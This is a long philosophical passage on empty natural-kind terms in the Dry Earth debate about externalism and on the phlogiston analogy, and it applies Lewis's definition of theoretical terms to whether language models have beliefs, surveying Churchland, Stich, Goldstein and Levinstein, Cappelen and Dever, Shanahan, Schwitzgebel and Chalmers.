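Ball goes further and imagines a planet called Unearth, which shares no substances with Earth, even at the subatomic level. Its inhabitants know no chemistry, but they are good astronomers. Their religion includes beliefs about "schmwater", a substance that looks and tastes like the liquid they drink and is found on a planet at certain coordinates, which happen to be Earth's. Ball thinks that "schmwater" expresses the concept *water*, although nobody on Unearth has ever been in contact with water or its ingredients.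 If he is right, Boghossian's list of ways to acquire the concept is incomplete. Premise 1 could still be true, because Ball's story has water in it, on Earth, and so doesn't settle the case that matters, in which there is no water to refer to.

### Segal's dilemma

Boghossian asks how Dry Oscar's concept is put together, and Segal, in *A Slim Book about Narrow Content* (2000), asks what it would apply to. Korman (2006) gives a test case in *What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth*. Suppose the mirage fades and, years later, a liquid with all the features people had believed in begins to fall as rain. If Dry Oscar finds some in his bath and shouts that there is real water in the bath, is he right?

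If he is right whatever the liquid consists of, his concept is motley, meaning that it applies to anything with the right surface properties, such as being clear, tasteless and drinkable. If he would be wrong about every possible liquid, his concept is necessarily vacuous, like *round square*. Segal thinks an externalist can't comfortably give either answer. He agrees that the concept seems motley, but says it would be ad hoc for an externalist to say so, because externalists deny that surface properties settle what "water" applies to on Earth. Extending their usual account to an empty word would make the concept necessarily vacuous, which Segal calls "plainly counterintuitive", since there are no ghosts but there might have been.

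Segal also has an argument that does not depend on what we would say about the rain. Even externalists should agree that all the physical facts about a world together fix which concepts people have there. Everything physical on Dry Earth has a counterpart on Earth, which also has water. Whatever gives Dry Oscar his concept should therefore give Oscar the same one. Sarah Sawyer replied in 2003 that the absence of water is itself a relevant difference. Similarly, a girl stops being an only child when her brother is born, even if nothing else is removed from the world. If Dry Oscar's concept depends partly on there being no water, Earth does not meet all the conditions for having it. I think Sawyer's reply answers this argument, though it doesn't establish which concept Dry Oscar has.

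### Korman's default conditionals

Korman defends a deliberately strong form of externalism, on the grounds that weaker forms will be safe if it survives. It has two parts:

- No possible sample of a natural kind could differ in its basic physical constitution from the actual samples.
- Nobody can have the concept of a natural kind without having been in causal contact with samples of it.

Korman uses "natural kind" to mean a kind whose actual samples all share a distinctive physical constitution. On Dry Earth, "water" names no such kind, so neither claim implies anything about it. Externalists can already say that *food* and *shelter* are motley concepts, which apply to things with no such shared constitution, and that duplicates must share these concepts. Nobody asks externalists to treat *food* as they treat *water*, and Korman sees no more reason to demand this for empty concepts.

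This shows that externalists are free to call Dry Oscar's concept motley. To give them a reason to do so, Korman considers what we would say if we turned out to be wrong about water here. Suppose that the Pacific consists of H₂O, the Atlantic of a second compound, the Mississippi of a third, and so on. He finds that most people would then be willing to count XYZ as water too. From such judgements he draws up a list of "default conditionals":

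1. If water turns out to have a uniform composition, then "water" applies in every possible situation to all and only samples with that composition.
2. If water turns out to have many different compositions, then "water" applies in every possible situation to all and only liquids that are like water on the surface.
3. If there turns out to be no water, then "water" applies in every possible situation to all and only samples with the surface features that people believed water to have.

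Oscar and Dry Oscar would make the same judgements about these cases, so they intend their words to follow the same conditionals. But different "if" clauses are true on the two planets. Oscar's word applies only to H₂O because the water around him has a uniform composition. Dry Oscar's word is motley because there is no water around him. Externalists need no special rule for Dry Earth to get this result, because Putnam's definition of "water" already required some fallback condition for a glass that turned out to hold gin.

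Some people think the rain in Dry Oscar's bath would not be water. They will want to rewrite the third conditional so that "water" applies to nothing in any possible situation. Kripke similarly argued that there could not have been unicorns. Korman does not think this would help Segal. If the intuition behind the rewritten conditional is correct, a vacuous concept is not counterintuitive, and Segal had no other objection to it. If the original conditional is correct, a motley concept is not ad hoc. Korman's intuition is that the rain would be water, but his reply works either way.

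The conditionals also undermine Boghossian's argument. Oscar can know by introspection that he has the concept he calls *water*, but not which of the conditionals has a true "if" clause, so he can't know a priori that his concept is of the sort that requires water. Externalists must then admit that Oscar does not know a priori whether his concept is motley. Korman thinks they should admit this gladly, since they gave up long ago on knowing all of a concept's properties a priori.

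Korman plays down a different problem. The list of conditionals is the same for all the duplicates, so it depends only on what is in their heads. It also works like a function that takes a planet as input and gives a content as output, which is how some philosophers, known as two-dimensionalists, define narrow content, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Korman says that we can accept the conditionals without counting them as part of what "water" means. A moderate internalist could reasonably answer that he and Korman disagree only about what to call them. That answer isn't enough for Segal, because he thinks that "water" means the same thing on every planet, and Korman's conditionals give it different contents on different planets.

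### Whether a concept's parts are all in the head

Boghossian's case against a compound concept relied on the principle that if Oscar's concept is atomic, the corresponding concept in any duplicate of Oscar must be atomic too. Korman offers two counterexamples.

He takes one of them from Ball. The concept *H₂O* is compound because it has *hydrogen* and *oxygen* as parts. Oscar hears the word as "aichtuwo" and thinks it is just another name for water. Burge's patient shared his doctor's concept of arthritis although he misunderstood it, and by the same reasoning Oscar shares the chemists' compound concept. Oscar has a duplicate in a community that has not discovered the periodic table. The experts there use "H₂O" as a simple word because it sounds clever, so the duplicate's concept is atomic, meaning it has no parts.

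In Korman's other example, he and a duplicate each stipulate that a new word, "F", expresses the atomic concept *two* if there are aliens and the compound concept *the even prime* if there are none. There are aliens in Korman's world but none in his duplicate's. Their words therefore express concepts that differ in structure, although the two men are the same inside.

Boghossian could reply that a word heard as "aichtuwo" has no parts in Oscar's mind, whatever chemists know about it. His principle is very plausible if "atomic" describes a concept's vehicle, since duplicates have the same vehicles. Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye defined it this way in 1998, counting a concept as atomic if the mental symbol for it has no symbols as parts. By this definition "aichtuwo" is atomic for both Oscar and his duplicate, so Korman has no counterexample. Korman's examples are much stronger if "atomic"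 describes the concept's content, because externalists already think that content depends on the community and the surroundings.

Boghossian has a problem under either definition. If the principle is about vehicles, Dry Oscar's concept is atomic, but there could still be a fact about what it would apply to. A symbol without parts can apply to exactly the things that fit a long description. *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* gives the example of somebody who learns *bachelor* first and *unmarried* later, as a word for what bachelors and spinsters have in common. Her concept *bachelor* has no parts, yet it applies to all and only unmarried men. Dry Oscar's concept could likewise be atomic and apply to any clear, tasteless liquid found in rivers and taps. The speakers' readiness to call such a liquid "water" would settle what the concept applies to, even without a sample.

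Other externalists also treat the concept as atomic but not as motley. According to *Content Externalism and The Problem of Self-Knowledge* (Stubbs 2021), McLaughlin and Tye propose that Dry Oscar's concept does not need conditions of application at all. This avoids Boghossian's question about what the concept would apply to, but it leaves us no way to say whether Dry Oscar is right about the liquid in his bath.

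Tom Stoneham and Sanford Goldberg do answer the question. In 1999, Stoneham proposed that an empty word of this kind refers to the property of being identical with nothing, which a thing *x* would have if

¬∃y (y = x).

Nothing could have this property, since everything is identical with itself. Goldberg instead takes the referent to be the empty set, the set with no members. Either proposal gives Dry Oscar's concept a definite condition that no liquid could meet, so "There is water in the bath" is false whatever the bath contains. Under both proposals, "water" and "phlogiston" also have the same referent on Dry Earth, so Goldberg adds that words with the same referent can differ in meaning if they play different roles in people's thinking.

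### Besson's two kinds of emptiness

Besson (2012), in *Empty Natural Kind Terms and Dry-Earth*, thinks that none of these replies succeeds. She begins with a difference between names and words for kinds. A name such as "Vulcan" has only to refer to its bearer. "Horse" has to refer to a kind and also to apply to the individual horses. A word for a kind can therefore be empty in two ways:

- It may refer to a kind that has no samples. The dodo is a partial example, since there are no dodos left but arguably still such a kind as the dodo.
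- It may fail to refer to any kind at all.

The distinction matters because an externalist needs something outside the speaker to help fix the meaning. A kind without samples might do this, but if the word refers to no kind, there is nothing left to do it. Besson then sets out four things that somebody could say about "water" on Dry Earth:

- (a) It means the same as on Earth.
- (b) It means something different, and is still a word for a natural kind.
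- (c) It means nothing.
- (d) It means something, but is not a word for a natural kind.

Internalists choose (a), but externalists can't, because it would make their view trivial. Dry Earth has neither H₂O nor XYZ, so if "water" means the same there as on Earth, there is just as much reason to think it means the same there as on Twin Earth. It would then mean the same on Earth and Twin Earth, which externalists deny.

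Besson raises the same objection to Sainsbury's account of empty names. If the practice of using a name does not depend on its having a referent, she argues, the practices of using "water" on Earth and Dry Earth will count as the same. That doesn't seem to follow, since the practices began with different people on different planets. But if different origins are enough to make the practices different, then "water" also differs in meaning between two planets that both have lakes of H₂O, which no externalist wants. Sainsbury's account works better for names like "Vulcan", where we don't expect strangers on another planet to share our word.

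Korman's motley concept comes under (d) when it is compound, because the word then abbreviates a description. Besson rejects this because she finds the move to a description ad hoc. "Jade" is true of two different minerals, which is a reason to explain it by what they have in common, but Dry Earth has no minerals or liquids to have anything in common. She also objects that the surroundings could fix what a word means without fixing what sort of meaning it has. Externalists who made this move would also have to answer Kripke's objections to descriptions.

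I think Korman can answer the charge of being ad hoc. The reason for using a description is that Dry Oscar and his neighbours would go on to apply the word to anything with certain features, not that several liquids share those features. They would do this whether there were no samples or too many. Besson's worry about the sort of meaning the word has is stronger, but it applies only if the concept is compound. If Dry Oscar has an atomic concept that applies to all watery liquids, his word has no descriptive parts, so Besson's argument against (d) doesn't apply to it.

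That leaves (b), which Besson considers the only plausible way for an externalist to keep a meaningful word for a natural kind. She requires that the word refer to something on Dry Earth, and that this referent explain why the word means something different there. She then tests each candidate referent.

On Dry Earth, "water" might refer to the same kind of thing as on Earth, even though Dry Earth has no samples of it. It is then hard to see why the word's meaning should differ from its meaning on Earth. Externalists say that "water" means the same on a planet with 100 samples as on one with 10, so it would be odd if going from 10 to 0 changed the meaning. Choosing water over XYZ as the referent would also be arbitrary, because Dry Earth has no samples of either. We are inclined to choose water only because we live on Earth.

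"Water" might instead refer to a kind peculiar to Dry Earth, which Besson and Korman call "dwater". But nobody can say what dwater's chemical structure would be, and if kinds can exist without samples, then water and XYZ exist on Dry Earth as well. Nothing about how people there use the word would make it refer to dwater rather than to water or XYZ.

The last candidate is the empty set, or a function that assigns the empty set to every possible situation. There is only one empty set and only one such function, so the choice is not arbitrary. But it makes "Water is phlogiston" true on Dry Earth, which sounds wrong. Goldberg can say that the two words still differ in meaning because they have different roles, but Besson calls this a substantial concession to internalism. She adds that if roles can supply meaning for empty words, they could do so for all words, and it would be simpler to drop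 the referents.

Goldberg's position can be written out to see whether this last objection works. Let the meaning of a word be a pair of its referent and its role, with *w* for the role that "water" plays on all three planets and *p* for the role of "phlogiston". The meanings are then:

- "water" on Earth: ⟨H₂O, *w*⟩
- "water" on Twin Earth: ⟨XYZ, *w*⟩
- "water" on Dry Earth: ⟨∅, *w*⟩
- "phlogiston" on Dry Earth: ⟨∅, *p*⟩

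All four meanings are different, so Besson's requirement is met. Goldberg's account needs the roles to distinguish the two words on Dry Earth, and the referents to distinguish "water" on the three planets. An externalist therefore can't simplify the account by keeping only the roles. Goldberg concedes to internalists that part of the meaning depends only on what is in the head. But his account is still externalist, because externalism requires only that content depend partly on the surroundings. It remains a real problem that the account makes "Water is phlogiston" true.

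Besson thinks externalists have been too quick to dismiss (c), on which "water" means nothing on Dry Earth. It follows naturally from their view and, without further assumptions, makes the word differ in meaning between the planets. The usual objection is that people on Dry Earth seem to understand each other, and that we can tell which of their sentences are false. Besson would like to see how much of this an externalist could explain without giving the word a meaning. She thinks this was also Segal's real challenge. She takes him to be asking whether Dry Oscar has any concept at all, while Korman took him to be asking whether the concept is vacuous.

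Internalists who hold that "water" means the same everywhere but refers to nothing on Dry Earth must also say whether "Water is wet" is false there or neither true nor false, and they may need a free logic like Sainsbury's. Segal can avoid this by making the concept motley. But if it is motley on Dry Earth and means the same on every planet, it must be motley on Earth too. XYZ would then be water, which contradicts the intuition that began the debate.

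Besson ends by doubting that Dry Earth is a good test. On Twin Earth there are two liquids, and most people can see why the same word might be true of one and not the other. On Dry Earth there is no second liquid, and it is much less obvious that the word means something different there. Externalists have to say it does to keep their theory, so they can't also use the difference as evidence for it. She is right, but her point also weakens the case against them. Boghossian and Segal wanted to show that externalists have nothing coherent to say about an empty word, and Korman and Goldberg have each given them something coherent to say. To choose between those accounts, we would have to know how people on Dry Earth would use their word if it rained, and even then philosophers might disagree about whether they were using it correctly.

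The table shows what "water" applies to, in any possible situation, as people on each planet use it.

| View | Earth | Twin Earth | Dry Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segal's internalism | Any liquid with the surface properties of water | The same | The same |
| Externalism with object-dependence, which Boghossian thinks externalists must accept | H₂O only | XYZ only | The word expresses no concept |
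| Externalism with Korman's third conditional as he states it | H₂O only | XYZ only | Any liquid with the surface properties that people believed water to have |
| Externalism with the third conditional rewritten, or with Stoneham's property | H₂O only | XYZ only | Nothing |
| Goldberg's externalism | H₂O only | XYZ only | Nothing, though the word differs in meaning from other empty words |
| McLaughlin and Tye's proposal | H₂O only | XYZ only | The word expresses an atomic concept that needs no conditions of application |

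## Phlogiston, and whether "belief" names anything in a machine

"Phlogiston", which Boghossian compared with "water" on Dry Earth, was the central term of a working chemical theory for most of the eighteenth century. Chemists now agree that no such substance exists. Some philosophers suspect that "belief" and "desire" will also turn out to refer to nothing. If they are right, a researcher who calls a state in a language model a belief is mistaken whichever state they pick, because there are no beliefs in the model or anywhere else.

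### The gas that Priestley breathed

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl developed the phlogiston theory in the early 1700s. It held that everything that burns contains phlogiston and releases it in burning. According to the theory, metals also contain phlogiston, which escapes when they are heated in air and leaves a powder called a calx. Heating the calx with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, restores the metal. A candle in a closed jar soon goes out because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston. The theory gave a single explanation of burning, rusting and smelting, and chemists still think these processes are closely related.

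But phlogiston theory had the direction wrong. A calx weighs more than the metal it came from, which is odd if the metal has lost something. In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier argued that the metal takes up a gas from the air, which he later named oxygen.

Joseph Priestley had already collected this gas. In 1774 he heated the red calx of mercury with a burning lens and found that a candle burned far more brightly in the gas it released than in ordinary air. A mouse lived for half an hour in an amount he had expected to last fifteen minutes. He concluded that the gas could absorb so much phlogiston because it contained almost none, and he called it "dephlogisticated air".

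If "dephlogisticated air" means air that has lost its phlogiston, it refers to nothing. Yet when Priestley wrote that the mouse did well in dephlogisticated air, he seems to have said something true about oxygen. Philip Kitcher explained this in 1978 by arguing that a scientific term can pick out its referent in different ways on different occasions. Sometimes Priestley meant whatever fitted the theory's description. At other times he meant the gas in his apparatus, whatever it was, and so referred to oxygen.

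Kitcher's account lets a historian credit Priestley with discoveries without saying that phlogiston exists. It is harder to apply to sentences that mix the two uses, such as "dephlogisticated air keeps a candle burning because it takes up phlogiston". The account also has a limit that matters for machines, since a word can refer to a real thing and still misdescribe it. Some of Priestley's uses of "dephlogisticated air" refer to oxygen, but oxygen is not air that has lost its phlogiston.

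### Lewis's definition of theoretical terms

David Lewis gave a general method in 1970 for saying what the terms of a theory name. Here is that method applied to a small version of the phlogiston theory.

1. Write the whole theory as one long sentence, T[*p*, *d*], where *p* is "phlogiston" and *d* is "dephlogisticated air". All the other words, such as "burn", "metal" and "candle", are ones that people understood before they had the theory.
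2. Replace the new terms with variables to get T[*x*, *y*].
3. Say that something fits: ∃*x* ∃*y* T[*x*, *y*]. Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey.
4. Let the terms name whatever uniquely fits:

⟨*p*, *d*⟩ = ι⟨*x*, *y*⟩ T[*x*, *y*]

The symbol ι means "the", so the formula reads "phlogiston and dephlogisticated air are the pair of things that make the theory true". There is such a pair only if

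∃*x* ∃*y* ∀*u* ∀*v* (T[*u*, *v*] ↔ (*u* = *x* ∧ *v* = *y*)).

Otherwise the terms name nothing. Lewis compared the method to a detective who tells the people in a drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder and describes what each of them did. His listeners understand "X" from the story alone, and if nobody did those things, "X" names nobody. The method extends Russell's treatment of "Vulcan" to several words defined together, so each word can appear in the definitions of the others without circularity.

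Hardly any theory is true in every detail, so Lewis also let a term name something that nearly fits. A simple way to do this is to require only that most of the claims be true. For a theory with three claims, A, B and C, the requirement becomes

(A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C).

He did not say exactly how near is near enough, but he gave "phlogiston" as an example of a term that fails.

The word "phlogiston" names nothing, because each real thing that fits some of the theory's claims fails important others. In the 1780s Priestley heated a calx of lead in what we now call hydrogen. The gas disappeared and metallic lead appeared, so he concluded that hydrogen was phlogiston. Hydrogen does turn some calxes back into metals, but metals do not contain it, and neither does pure charcoal, which still burns. Electrons fit other claims. Metals lose electrons when they rust and regain them in smelting,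 and electrons give metals the shine that chemists had attributed to phlogiston. But the theory also held that a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air has filled with phlogiston, and the air does not fill with electrons.

"Dephlogisticated air" is a better candidate for naming something real than "phlogiston" is. Oxygen fits everything Priestley said about how to make the gas and what happens to candles and mice in it, and fails to fit only the claims that mention phlogiston. The term would therefore name oxygen under a lenient version of Lewis's method that gave those claims little weight.

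### "Belief" and "goal" as terms of a theory

In 1972 Lewis applied the method to the mind. The theory is now common-sense psychology, or "folk psychology", which consists of the platitudes about thoughts, perceptions and actions that everybody knows. Many of these mention beliefs and desires together, so the method defines the two as a pair. Let B and G be relations between a system and a proposition. One platitude is then:

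If G(*s*, *q*), and B(*s*, that doing *a* will bring about *q*), then *s* will do *a*, other things being equal.

"Believes" names whatever relation fills the place of B in all the platitudes, and "has the goal" names whatever fills the place of G. The definition doesn't mention brains, so a machine's states could qualify. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a similar procedure for language models. A researcher lists the standard functions of belief, desire and intention, looks for an internal state that performs the functions of exactly one of them, and concludes that the state is that attitude. The paper also criticises how researchers have used their tools to do this.

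Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that folk psychology may be so badly wrong that nothing plays the roles it assigns to beliefs and desires. He objected that it explains little about sleep, mental illness, memory or how anyone catches a ball, and that it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, while people have stopped using it to explain the weather and the sea. He also argued that it does not connect with what biologists and neuroscientists have found about the brain. He expected neuroscience to replace beliefs and desires with something else, as chemists replaced phlogiston with oxygen. This view is called eliminativism.

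A common objection is that an eliminativist must believe that there are no beliefs. Churchland answered with a parody in which a defender of "vital spirit" tells his critics that if they were right, they would be dead. Like this defender, anyone who makes the objection assumes the theory that their opponent rejects.

His examples are a bigger weakness. Few people ever tried to explain catching a ball by listing the catcher's beliefs, so folk psychology's failure to explain it is better evidence that folk psychology is incomplete than that beliefs don't exist. Folk psychology does well at everyday predictions, such as that a friend who thinks the train leaves at six will be at the station before then, and neuroscientists have no better way to make them. Lavoisier, by contrast, could explain the same experiments that Priestley explained with phlogiston. Chalmers grants that belief and desire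 may be crude categories, but thinks any replacement will still include something like goals and models of the world.

In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave a version of the argument that applies directly to neural networks. We ordinarily think of beliefs as separate items, so a woman may have two beliefs that would each lead her to drive to the office, yet go because of only one. The three philosophers described a small network that had learned to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. It stored all 16 in the same set of weights, so every answer drew on all of them. They argued that no part of the network was the belief that dogs have fur, and that it made no sense to ask which stored proposition had caused an answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

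Larger networks seem to keep facts somewhat more separate. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered the weights in one layer of a GPT model so that it gave Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, while most of its unrelated answers stayed the same. This suggests that a researcher can change one fact without retraining the whole network, although it doesn't show whether the model believed the fact. Chalmers adds that a system can have attitudes even if its design has no separate places for them.

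### Stich and the theory of reference

Stich was once sympathetic to eliminativism, but in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) he argued that its defenders had skipped a step. They infer from folk psychology being badly wrong that "belief" refers to nothing, but whether this follows depends on how words refer.

On a descriptive theory such as Lewis's, a term names whatever fits the theory that uses it. If that theory is wrong enough, nothing fits, so a term can easily fail to name anything. On a causal theory of the kind Kripke and Putnam made popular, a word refers to whatever kind of thing people were in contact with when they began to use it, even if most of what they said about it was false. Ancient astronomers were wrong about what stars consist of, how far away they are and why they move across the sky, but the stars they were talking about exist. William Lycan suggested in 1988 that "belief"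 works like this. If so, Churchland's future neuroscience would be a better theory of beliefs.

Causal theories can make it too hard for a word to fail to refer. Every chemist who saw a fire was in contact with something that made it burn, so a causal theory could imply that "phlogiston" was a name for oxygen all along, which we do not want. A defender can require the referent to be roughly the sort of thing speakers had in mind. Putnam's definition of "water" already required the glass to hold the right sort of liquid. But this requirement brings back some description, and with it Lewis's question of how closely something must fit a description to count as the referent.

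Stich doubted that there was any fact about which theory of reference is correct. In 1998 he and Michael Bishop added that even the correct theory would not settle what exists, because we would also need a principle connecting reference with existence. Philosophers who argue from reference, including Kitcher, seldom defend such a principle. The argument counts against quick defences of belief as much as against eliminativism, so Lycan cannot show that beliefs exist just by preferring a causal theory.

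Of the two theories of reference, the one that better supports the existence of beliefs in people can make beliefs harder to find in machines. Suppose people introduced "belief" for a kind of state in human beings, and that the kind depends on how human brains work. The word then very likely names something in us, but a state in a language model that behaved the same way might not be a belief, just as XYZ is not water. Lewis's method would count that state as a belief if it played the right role. *AI Wellbeing* mentions a view like the first, psychofunctionalism, which defines belief by the role it has in the scientific study of human cognition and so may exclude artificial systems. Chalmers thinks our word "belief" is less closely tied to human beings than that.

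### Arguments about language models

A representationalist needs evidence that language models have suitable internal vehicles. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collect five conditions from different theories of representation and argue that the models satisfy all of them:

- **Information.** The states carry information about the world. In the Othello network, probes read the contents of each square with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent.
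- **Causal power.** Changing a state changes what the model does.
- **Reasoning.** The model reasons with its states in patterns that folk psychology would lead us to expect.
- **Structure.** The relations among the states mirror the relations among the things they represent, as with a model's representations of colours and directions.
- **Selection.** Something like evolution shaped the states, in this case training.

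Goldstein and Levinstein use another result from Othello to answer the sceptic's objection that the models have only memorised a great many answers. Every game begins with one of four moves, and the researchers excluded one of these openings from the training data. The network played just as well after that opening, so it can't have been relying on a list of games it had seen.

None of this shows that the models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein think a believer must also be disposed to act, and they find the evidence that models have such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive. They describe a study by Mei and colleagues of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split some money and a responder accepts or refuses. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more after playing the responder. Newer programs can break a software task into steps, write and test code, and change the plan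 when it fails, which is hard to describe without mentioning goals.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention several complications: the user sets the goals, each session begins without memories of earlier ones, and what looks like a goal may be a patchwork of tendencies from training, instructions and the prompt. The first two seem less serious than the last, since an employee can adopt an employer's goals and people with severe amnesia still have beliefs. But if the tendencies conflict whenever a user rewords a request, the system may have no single goal.

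*AI Wellbeing* has an easier case, because the language agents it discusses are more than bare models. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent keeps a file of English sentences about what it has seen and what it wants. A program feeds the important ones to a language model, which plans the agent's day. One agent, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting people and asking what they would like to do there. The sentences in the file meet Jerry Fodor's three conditions for beliefs and desires: they can be true or false, they affect what the agent does, and the agent's behaviour roughly follows common-sense psychology. *AI Wellbeing* adds that the agents have a language of thought, which is English.

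This is a strong argument on a representationalist view, since anyone can delete the sentence and see whether the party still takes place. It also fits Lewis's functionalism, because the designers built the files to play the roles that folk psychology assigns to beliefs and desires. But it doesn't show that the language model inside the agent has beliefs of its own.

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour well, even if no internal file records them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise this view in response to a puzzle about reference. A photocopier can only pass on names that people have already used, but a language model can introduce a new name for something and go on using it. If the model has intentions, they can explain what the name refers to. By this standard, very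 simple systems might have beliefs and desires, and the view does not require them to be conscious or intelligent.

Whether beliefs and desires explain a model's behaviour is an empirical question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that attributing beliefs predicts the behaviour of highly capable models well, but not necessarily that of early ones. The main threat to such explanations is instability, since a small change in a prompt can produce a very different answer. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing a poem has no interest in chess. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce all the different answers, which do not always reflect what the model believes. The second reply needs independent evidence of what the model believes,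 because otherwise an interpreter could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much stronger conclusion, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. They start from everyday observation:

1. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it correctly.
2. Anything that reliably answers a variety of questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them.
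3. Answering is an action. Anything that acts has intentions, and anything that has intentions has goals.
4. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They present these links as reasonable inferences, not as true by definition. They also think many sceptics commit a simple fallacy by moving from "it predicts the next word" to "it only predicts the next word". A hundred-dollar bill, for example, consists of dyed fibres but is also worth a hundred dollars.

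Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, would resist the argument at step 1. He warns that as models get better at imitating human language, we are more likely to take words such as "knows" and "believes" too literally, and he advises us to keep reminding ourselves how the systems work. If we ask who first walked on the Moon, the underlying model predicts which words are most likely to come next. For Shanahan, belief in the full sense also requires being able to check what one says against the world and change one's mind.

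The dispute depends on what counts as answering. A pocket calculator reliably gives correct results for a wide variety of sums. If it answers questions, then by step 2 it has beliefs about arithmetic, which few people would accept. If it does not, because it doesn't understand the sums, then "ChatGPT answers questions" already assumes understanding and is not the simple observation Cappelen and Dever need. Shanahan, for his part, would have to say why models don't meet his requirement when they revise an answer after a user corrects them or after they look something up.

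*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a position between them. It treats ordinary talk about language models as some evidence that the models have knowledge, beliefs and desires, though other evidence could overturn it. It recommends more caution about consciousness, because ordinary talk is a weaker guide there.

### Four platitudes, scored

A small version of Lewis's method shows how these disagreements affect the verdict. Suppose that folk psychology contained only four platitudes about a belief that *p*:

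- **Evidence.** It tends to appear when the system meets good evidence for *p* and to disappear when the system meets good evidence against it.
- **Action.** It tends to combine with the system's goals to produce actions that would achieve them if *p* were true.
- **Inference.** It tends to combine with other beliefs to produce their obvious consequences.
- **Range.** It guides the system in many different tasks, however somebody words the question.

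A state scores 1 if it satisfies a platitude, ½ if it partly does and 0 if it does not. For the thermostat, the candidate state is its record that the room is at 60 degrees. For the language model and the person, it is a belief that Paris is the capital of France.

| | Thermostat | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Action | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Inference | 0 | 1 | 1 |
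| Range | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **4** |
| Strict threshold (all 4) | No belief | No belief | Belief |
| Lenient threshold (at least 3) | No belief | Belief | Belief |

The model gets half a point for evidence because it can accept a correction during a conversation but may lose it afterwards, since its weights don't change. It gets half a point for action because Goldstein and Levinstein doubt whether it has coherent goals. Taking off another half-point would put it below the lenient threshold.

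The score also depends on the proposition. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel reports asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, listed the elements in order, and then concluded that the answer was cobalt. For that proposition, the model would score 0 for inference, 0 for range and 1 in total, which is less than the thermostat scores for the temperature. Newer models may well do better, but the example shows why the question "do language models have beliefs?" has no single answer.

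The wording of the platitudes matters as much as the threshold. If "tends to" became "always", people would lose points too, since everybody sometimes overlooks obvious consequences and ignores good evidence. Under the strict threshold, nobody would have beliefs. Churchland reaches the same conclusion, but here it would follow from unreasonable wording rather than a discovery about the brain. Giving every platitude equal weight is also a simplification. Chalmers thinks the link with action is probably part of believing and desiring, so a system without that link might not count as having beliefs or desires, however well it satisfied the other platitudes.

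The table also leaves out one of Lewis's requirements. Write P₁*x* for "*x* satisfies the first platitude", and so on. A system with a belief must make this true:

∃*x* (P₁*x* ∧ P₂*x* ∧ P₃*x* ∧ P₄*x*)

A test of behaviour may establish only this:

∃*x* P₁*x* ∧ ∃*x* P₂*x* ∧ ∃*x* P₃*x* ∧ ∃*x* P₄*x*

The second formula allows four different states to satisfy the four platitudes. A model might answer questions about Paris with one mechanism and plan trips to France with another, and no single state would play the whole role of a belief. This doesn't matter to an interpretationist, because the behaviour is the same. A representationalist has to look inside the model to find out whether one state plays the whole role. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like.

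### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel wants a way to talk about machines that avoids some of this dispute. He thinks believing something means having the right dispositions, whatever produces them. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so, to avoid buying them and to feel revolted at the sight of them. Feeling revolted is a conscious experience, so on his view a machine with no experiences could at best be an in-between case of a believer.

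He therefore introduces "belief*", which needs only the behaviour and whatever internal states we can define in terms of it. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if:

- it consistently says so when somebody asks;
- it often says so when the fact is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies it or claims not to know;
- it commonly draws the obvious consequences when they matter;
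- all this stays fairly stable unless new evidence turns up.

Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 met these conditions for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general. ChatGPT 4.5, for example, was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. It will be hard to avoid talking about what robots believe. If somebody secretly moves a patient's pills and the nursing robot goes to the old drawer, everyone will say that it thinks the pills are still there. Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk when they speak, and the meaning of "belief" to change eventually as a result.

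Chalmers's generalized attitudes are less demanding, and even a thermostat can have them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a talk for the Simons Foundation, he also describes the systems we chat with as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". He thinks several notions are close to belief, and that arguments about which one is really belief are partly about how to use the word.

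These proposals may save the claim that machines have beliefs, or they may replace it with a different claim. In 1783 a chemist could have followed Priestley and kept "phlogiston" as a name for hydrogen. "Phlogiston exists" would then have been true, but Stahl would still have been wrong about candles and metals. Similarly, a new definition can make it true that a thermostat has a "goal" without showing that it has anything like a human desire.

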